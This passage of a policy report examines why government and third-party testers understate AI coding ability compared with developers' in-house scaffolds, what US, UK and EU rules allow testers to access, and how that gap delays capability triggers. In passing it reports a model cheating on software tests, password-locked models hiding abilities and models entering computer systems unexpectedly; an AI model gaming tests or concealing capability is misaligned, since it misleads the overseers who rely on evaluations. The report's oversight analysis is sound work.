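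According to Anthropic, CAISI and AISI covered weapons, hacking, safeguards and misalignment. That list does not include automated AI research, so the evidence on that subject came from Anthropic's own tests. In one, Opus 4.6 made the training code for a small language model 34 times faster, above the 4-fold threshold. In another, it wrote a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language that passed 65.8% of the complex tests, below the 90% threshold. If CAISI or AISI had rerun these tasks with its own scaffold, the results would have shown directly how far an outside tester's scores fall short of Anthropic's.

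Anthropic promised both bodies a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report. They may learn Anthropic's best results from the report without having to reproduce them, but they would still have to trust the company's account of how it got those results.

### The UK institute's checklist

AISI has published more work on elicitation than most governments' testers. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that staff developed over two months because their methods had been inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis and run a small pilot. As in METR's guidelines, they use separate tasks for tuning and scoring, and fix obvious failures. They also check that the model uses its tools properly, try every prompting technique that might help, and record both failed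 and successful ideas so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

The checklist still leaves a lot to the tester's skill. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of its advice as norms that will change. It cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If that range holds for coding, a tester who skips these steps could underestimate a model by a generation or more.

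AISI's examples of elicitation are improving prompts, adding tools, choosing among several answers, building scaffolds, and having models criticise one another, none of which involves further training. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with password-locked models showed that fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses, so a checklist can't replace access to the weights or a training service.

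AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what different kinds of malicious users could do, given their skills and computing resources. This suits a test of misuse, but AISI would need to put much more effort into elicitation to match a developer's own engineers. Its work does cover autonomous systems, and its token study measured coding directly.

In 2024, AISI offered to buy or license leading outside scaffolds that improved planning, execution and coding (Wang, Arbeid and colleagues, *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*). Applicants had until 30 November 2024 to propose a scaffold, and successful applicants had until 15 March 2025 to deliver it in a form that ran on Inspect, AISI's own evaluation software.

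Buying a scaffold saves staff time and lets a small team draw on the work of many engineers. But a scaffold that takes months to commission may suit existing models better than the ones released by the time it is ready, and no developer had a reason to sell its best in-house tools through an open competition. The programme could therefore help AISI keep up with public techniques, but not with in-house tools such as Anthropic's experimental scaffold.

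### Agreements that can change within weeks

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities.

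These terms solve two common problems, refusals and late access. The announcement refers to capabilities relevant to national security and does not mention coding or automated AI research. But it also allows for "other research", so the agreements may permit tests of coding or automated AI research, though CAISI has not announced any.

CAISI's capacity is a more basic limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research. The tokens alone for five repeats of a project like the Bun port would cost over 8% of its annual budget.

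The UK institute, AISI, has more money but depends on foreign companies for access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had checked them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, in The Business Times, reports that the White House reversed course on the request in October.

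The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed" about permanence (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Later that month, the government announced another £120 million for AISI (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). AISI can spend the money on tokens and engineers, but the funding doesn't oblige US companies to hand over unreleased models.

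### The EU's powers

The EU has the strongest legal powers of the governments discussed here. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include most leading coding models. The Commission's *Article 92* page summarises its power to evaluate these models.

Under the article of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can evaluate a model to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, so it doesn't need a large testing staff of its own.

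The Commission may request access to the model through an API, the interface programmers use, or through other technical means, including source code. Its request must set a deadline and mention the possible fines, according to the text published by activeMind.legal. CAISI had its week with Opus 4.6 without any such deadline or penalty.

It is less clear whether the Commission could obtain a developer's best scaffold. A scaffold consists of source code, but Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a developer could argue that its in-house tools are separate software. The Commission could reply that it can't assess a coding agent's risks without the scaffold that lets the model act as an agent.

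The draft regulation on these procedures was more specific. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that access could include internal access, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model. The draft also mentioned inspecting and modifying, which might allow fine-tuning. Each decision would have to state the components and conditions of access, and those conditions could perhaps include a token budget. The first recital of the adopted regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, repeats the Act's wording about APIs and source code.

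The Act has a serious gap for models that a company uses only in-house. Its definition, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model that writes most of a company's research code could fall under that exception until the company releases it. The Commission might argue that daily use across a company goes beyond research and development, but that case would be harder to win.

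For released models, the Commission may not need to reproduce the developer's result. Under Article 91, as published in SpringLex's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), it can request the developer's required documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That could include the developer's highest score on a coding test and the scaffold and budget used to get it. Article 91 doesn't require the developer to volunteer this, so the Commission would need to know what to ask for.

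The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, covers elicitation in much more detail than Article 92 does. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for systemic risks. Evaluation teams should have adequate time, computing power, staff and access to the model. Signatories should also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and report their results to the EU's AI Office, generally before release. An ordinary coding score matters under the Code only as evidence about systemic risks.

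### US laws and voluntary pledges

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also assess the risks of using models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, by default every three months.

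The law therefore reaches some models that the EU's definition may exclude. But it doesn't let the state run those models, and a summary of catastrophic risk doesn't have to include any coding score. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. According to the same report, California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The difference between developers' and outside testers' results could matter most when developers use AI in their own research.

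Ziosi says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but would uncover under-elicitation only if the company's framework set a standard for elicitation or the auditor reran some of the tests.

The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order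 states that it creates no mandatory licence for new models.

Thirty days is more than four times as long as CAISI had with Opus 4.6. But the threshold depends on hacking ability, so a model that excelled at building software but was only ordinary at hacking could fall below it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the framework, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't judge how much elicitation the government intends to do.

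On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the accord's four voluntary commitments: internal controls during training and deployment, a team to oversee them, an outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the findings. The outside party assesses the company's safety practices, which it could do without running a coding test.

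The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which addresses incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. They provide little information about how well a model can program.

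The table compares what each set of rules offers a tester who wants to reproduce a developer's best coding result.

| Rules | Models used only in-house | Access to scaffold, fine-tuned versions and budget | Developer's best result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, if used only for research and development | Possibly, if the Commission requests it | Only if the Commission requests it | Deadline set in each request |
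| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Only models intended for the EU market | Adequate access and resources for evaluators | Results of systemic-risk tests | Generally before release |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in the developer's own risk assessments | No right of access | Not required | At release, and every three months by default for internal use |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Only if the developer offers them | By agreement | Not required | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
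| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes, through internal controls during training | Not among the commitments | Not required | Auditor by the end of 2026, minimum standards by the end of January 2027 |

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to report its best coding result as soon as it gets one. A specific request from the Commission comes closest, but the Commission probably couldn't make one until the model was on the market.

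### Why developers limit access

A good in-house scaffold or training method gives a company an advantage, which it could lose if a government tester later went to work for a rival. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in November. Executive Order 14409 addresses such concerns with confidentiality terms, limits on use and protection for intellectual property.

If a tester finds a large gap but has to keep it confidential, other evaluators will go on publishing the lower figure. The public needs to know the size of the gap far more than how the scaffold works. Publishing only the size would still give rivals some information, since those that learn of a large gain will look for its cause, but they would have to do most of the work of finding it themselves.

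Security is the best reason to refuse testers copies of the weights. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, and a version without safeguards could help criminals. CAISI already tests models without safeguards, which shows that developers and governments can manage some of this risk. Coding tests should be easier to arrange, because models rarely refuse to port a program and testers can usually use the ordinary model with its safeguards on.

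Tests also take up engineers' time, often just before a release, when they have little to spare. A developer might reasonably object to explaining its tools to several governments in the same week. Testing on a fixed timetable, as METR did with four companies, would spread out the work and include models that no one plans to release. Tokens are cheap for a large developer, though not always for the tester.

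The government side has conflicts of interest too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the executive order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes adding federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Using them would take more time and money, but could address developers' concerns about leaks and the public's about independence.

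### Testing without taking the tools away

If testers work on the developer's premises, they can use its scaffold and its newest checkpoint without taking copies. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to work this way, though the companies allow it voluntarily. The Associated Press points out that companies can limit such evaluators' access and stop using them. A government could legally require developers to allow this and give testers the right to publish scores. The testers would also need to talk freely with the developer's engineers.

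Alternatively, the developer could run the test while a government tester watches, so that it would not have to share any secret code. The tester would choose the tasks and keep them secret until the run. The developer would first declare its model, scaffold and token budget, then run the tasks and hand over the full records for grading. The tester would run the same tasks with its own set-up and publish the difference between the two results.

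Such a test could be fairly small if the gap is large. Suppose the developer solves 70 of 100 tasks and the tester solves 40. The gap is 30 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, assuming the two results are independent. A gap of 5 points would be much harder to measure, because it would take around 750 tasks to get the margin down to even 5 points.

The main weakness is that, if a high score would bring new restrictions, a developer could declare a mediocre scaffold and truthfully report the result. The tester could compare the declared set-up with internal records of what staff use, or require a senior executive to state in writing that the company knows of nothing much better. OpenAI gave METR a statement of this kind in 2025, but such statements would be more convincing if there were a legal penalty for false ones.

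A shared standard could save each tester from negotiating these points again. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Testers can cite these conditions in their requests, and a law or contract could refer to them, but the standard alone can't compel a developer to agree.

Governments could also require disclosure about AI's role in research and leave the testing for later. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed such a plan, under which companies would have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A company could comply without handing over a scaffold or any weights, and government testers could use its answers to decide which internal systems to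 ask for.

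## How long a gap could delay a coding trigger

A government that relies on an outside tester's score will respond late if the score understates what a model can do. The length of the delay depends on how far the tester's score falls below the developer's and how fast models are improving.

Suppose a coding trigger is a time horizon of *T* hours, and a developer's own set-up reaches it in month 0. If horizons double every *D* months, the developer's horizon after *t* months is

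*H*(*t*) = *T* · 2^(*t*/*D*).

A tester whose results are too low by a factor of *k* measures *H*(*t*)/*k*. This reaches *T* once 2^(*t*/*D*) equals *k*, so the tester sees the crossing late by

*t* = *D* · log₂(*k*).

If *k* is 2, the tester has to wait for the time horizon to double once more, and if *k* is 4, the horizon has to double twice. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months. METR estimated in January 2026 that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The table gives the delay for both doubling times.

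| Gap (*k*) | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.9 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 5.8 months |

A fairly small difference in scores can make a tester months late. In the earlier example, a scaffold that raised success on one-hour tasks from 50% to 60% made the horizon 1.6 times as long. If horizons double every four months, a tester without that scaffold would be 2.7 months late.

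When the tester measures a horizon equal to the trigger, *T*, the developer's horizon is already *k* times *T*, where *k* is the gap. With a 40-hour trigger and a gap of 2, the government would be responding to models with an 80-hour horizon. Faster progress shortens the delay but doesn't change how far past the trigger the models are when it ends.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes steady growth and a constant gap. The gap would widen if developers improved their in-house tools faster than outsiders improved theirs. Suppose *k* is 2 when the developer crosses the threshold and doubles every 12 months, while the developer's horizon doubles every 4 months. The tester's results then gain 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6 of a doubling per month, so the delay is six months instead of four. If the gap doubled as fast as the developer's horizon, the tester's results would stop rising and never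 reach the threshold.

Faster growth shortens the delay. With *k* = 4, the tester waits for two doublings. If the first takes four months and the second takes two, the delay is six months instead of eight. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, an 89-day doubling time would fall to 47 days, and a gap of 2 would delay the trigger by about a month and a half. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that its estimate comes from easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

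Horizons also rise in jumps as new models are released, so the formula at best gives an average delay over many cases. Suppose a new model raises a developer's horizon from 25 hours to 50, past a 40-hour trigger. A tester with a gap of 1.2 would measure about 42 hours and could report the crossing at once, but a tester with a gap of 1.3 would measure about 38 hours and have to wait for the next model.

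Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A gap measured on tasks of a few minutes would probably overstate the delay for a trigger set at 40 hours.

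Random error can be larger than any of the gaps in the table. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the doubling time is four months, the lower end is about 5 months behind the estimate and the upper end about 10 months ahead. But random error can raise or lower a result, whereas under-elicitation only lowers it, and repeating the same test doesn't correct for under-elicitation.

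Adding long tasks reduces the random error. When METR increased its tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, or from 8.6 months to 4.8. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks and used estimated times for the rest. If those estimated times are 1.5 times too long, a horizon in that range is too high by about the same factor, and a trigger would fire 2.3 months early.

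### Access, testing and publication

A tester also needs time to get access to a model, run the tests and publish the result. If these steps take *L* months from the model's first use inside the company, the total delay is

*L* + *D* · log₂(*k*).

The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are unusually well documented. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues count at least six weeks of internal use before the announcement.

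| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version | 0 |
| March | METR tests the model | 5–35 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 42 |
| 8 May | METR adds it to its public chart | 73 |

Six weeks of internal use and a month between announcement and publication add up to 73 days, or 2.4 months. METR's two weeks of testing don't add to the total because they fell within the six weeks. If horizons double every four months, they grow by half in 73 days.

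METR had some results well before the public did. Anthropic used them in its risk assessment before the announcement, and a government with an agreement to see such results could have seen them in early April. METR publishes a time horizon only after a model is public, and only if it is confident in the figure. It added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day of its release and Opus 4.6 about two weeks after release. The version of its page that added Mythos Preview lists Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

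If the gap *k* is 2 and horizons double every four months, an access lag *L* as long as Mythos Preview's makes the total delay 6.4 months. This holds only if *k* compares the developer's and the tester's results on the same checkpoint. If *k* compares the developer's newest internal model with a public one, it already includes the wait for access, and adding *L* would count that wait twice.

Testers can also be late for reasons unrelated to elicitation. On 5 November, METR wrote that Anthropic's models as of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In the 113 days between those dates, four weeks passed before METR began its assessment, the assessment took 11 weeks, and publication took another week.

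Anthropic had already published its view in August, but it was more confident in the public version than in the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

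### The kernel result in months

On the kernel task, the experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's result from just under 8 hours of estimated human work to over 40, a more than fivefold gap. A fivefold gap means a delay of 9.3 months if horizons double every four months (4 × log₂(5)), or nearly seven months if they double every 89 days. But Mythos Preview almost matched the result with the standard scaffold about two months later.

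Part of the explanation is that Mythos Preview was well above the trend. On Anthropic's index of general capability, progress in the period leading up to it was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. If horizon growth sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to between 0.9 and 2.2 months. The formula would then give a delay of 2.2 to 5 months, and the low end is close to what happened. Anthropic did not know whether later models would continue at this pace.

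The estimated delay also depends on how speed is converted to hours, because a small change in speed makes a large difference in Anthropic's estimate of hours. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between Anthropic's figures for 200-fold (8 hours) and 300-fold (40 hours) puts the older Opus 4.5's 252-fold speedup with the standard scaffold at about 20 hours. Starting from 20 hours, the gap is a factor of about 2 and the delay is at least four months, less than half the first figure.

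Neither the nine-month nor the two-month figure is a general estimate of the delay. The nine-month figure applies a doubling time from a large set of tasks to estimated hours on one task. The two-month figure depends on one release that happened to be a large jump, and it uses publication dates instead of run dates. A more general estimate would require the developer's and the tester's horizons on the same broad set of tasks, for several successive models.

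### Triggers that allow for the gap

A government can lower the trigger, get better results from the developer, or learn from older models how large the gap tends to be. The table compares four designs by the warnings they could miss and the false alarms they could cause.

| Design | Could miss | Could wrongly react to |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered by a safety factor | A gap larger than the factor allows for | Random error, or a tester with no real gap |
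| Duty to report the developer's best result | Methods the developer hasn't tried or doesn't disclose | The best of many attempts, or undetected cheating |
| Joint test with the developer's scaffold | A better scaffold or model the developer holds back | Faults in the tasks or grading |
| Retesting old models with new scaffolds | Anything until the new scaffold exists | Results nobody could have got at the time |

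With a safety factor *s*, the government acts when the tester measures *T*/*s*. The delay becomes *L* + *D* · log₂(*k*/*s*), which is zero if

*s* = *k* · 2^(*L*/*D*).

With a 40-hour trigger, a gap of 2, a lag of 2.4 months and a doubling time of four months, *s* is 2 × 1.5, or about 3, so the government should act on a measured horizon of about 13 hours. When the tester measures 13 hours, the developer is getting 26, and it reaches 40 when the result comes out. The alarm comes four months late if the gap is really 4, and four months early if the tester gets as much from the model as the developer does.

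Barnett and Thiergart point out that warning signs help only if they appear long enough before the dangerous ability and if tests are frequent enough to catch them. They see no reliable way to predict how long the gap between the signs and the ability will be. In the example, testing every three months could lengthen the lag by up to three months. To allow for the worst case, *s* would have to be about 5, which would put the trigger at just under 8 hours.

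A lower threshold can be easier to measure. METR's results above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are that long. The suite could hardly confirm a 40-hour horizon, but it could measure a 13-hour one much better. However, Mythos Preview had a measured horizon of at least 16 hours, so it would already have set off a 13-hour trigger by May. Kinniment and colleagues published an update to METR's measurements in November, which Newsroom America reports adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

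Lowering the threshold also makes false alarms more likely. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of roughly one doubling. With an error that large and no elicitation gap, a model with a true horizon of 6.6 hours would have about a 15% chance of setting off the 13-hour alarm, but less than a 1% chance of setting off a 40-hour alarm. If testers measured six such models, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 13-hour threshold would be about 60%, or somewhat less if using the same tasks for every model made the errors correlated.

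Requiring developers to report their best result could reduce both the gap and the wait for access, but much depends on when the report is due. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. For Mythos Preview, such a report, if it included coding scores, would have reached officials six weeks before the announcement. A quarterly report could have arrived after the announcement.

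OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI companies should have to publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development. These indicators would show how well agents do with the tools staff use, but OpenAI itself chose and measured the indicators it has published so far. For companies' figures to be comparable, a rule would have to specify the tasks, the number of attempts and how cheating is treated.

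Joint tests also use the developer's scaffold, but the tester can choose the tasks and read the records. This protects better against inflated scores than a report from the developer alone, though it can still leave the public with little evidence. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders can't judge that evidence for themselves because of the redactions.

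Retesting old models is the cheapest way for testers to estimate *k*. Their weights don't change, so if a model's score rises, the cause must be the scaffold, the budget, the tasks or the grading. Suppose a model had a 5-hour horizon in January and an 8-hour horizon with a new scaffold in July. The January result was too low by a factor of at least 1.6, and a similar gap today would delay a trigger by 2.7 months. But if the developer didn't have the new scaffold in January either, the retest overstates the gap at that time. Retesting also requires access to models that companies may have withdrawn.

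These designs work well together because retests can supply the figure for the safety factor, and a joint test can show whether an early alarm is real.

### Alarms that come too early

Critics can object that a coding trigger may fire because a model cheats or because the test covers only work at which models do unusually well. GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can matter. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the model's time horizon as 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. That difference equals 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A 40-hour trigger would have fired only under the counting rule that gave the higher figure.

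The second problem is harder to fix with a scoring rule. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can handle at OpenAI and Google. He says the difference is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

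OpenAI's own figures partly support his argument. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through these results, with each group of tasks placed at its middle length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is similar to METR's trend. But METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about five times as long as the October figure. If a government wanted to act at a certain horizon on real research work but measured it on METR's tasks, it might act more than nine months early.

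The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ and people estimated the working times. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. A trigger based on only one of these types would give a misleading picture of research as a whole. Tasks that need judgment are harder still. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful.

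A government can adjust its threshold for a known difference between a benchmark and real work. If horizons on the benchmark are about five times as long as those for real work, a government that wants to act at 8 hours of real work can set the trigger at 40 hours on the benchmark. It would have to check the ratio regularly, because Naam may be right that it is changing. It would also still have to allow for under-elicitation, since a tester can miss part of a model's ability on any test, narrow or broad.

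The response to a first alarm can also be modest. Officials could begin with a second test, a check for cheating and a request for the developer's internal records, and impose restrictions only if the result is confirmed. Experience with Mythos Preview supports checking first. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff made several claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. Some were competent execution of a person's plan.

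Someone independent needs to do the follow-up, however. Anthropic's index had also jumped unusually with Mythos Preview, and the company concluded from interviews that the gains it could identify came from human research. It couldn't publish the details, so the public had to trust the company's reasons for discounting the warning.

How readily a government should act depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a real warning is ten times as harmful as acting on a false alarm, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the action is a two-week retest, the ratio of these harms may be much higher than ten. If it is a halt to a company's training runs, the ratio may be much lower, and repeated false alarms would make officials less willing to respond to the next alarm.

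Governments could therefore use two signals, such as an outside test and a developer's internal records, and require either one or both depending on the response. Suppose each signal has a 15% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real crossing, and that their errors are independent. Acting on either signal would miss only 4% of real crossings but give a false alarm 28% of the time, which is acceptable for ordering a retest. Requiring both would reduce false alarms to about 2% but miss 36% of real crossings, so it makes sense only for burdensome measures that can wait for the retest.
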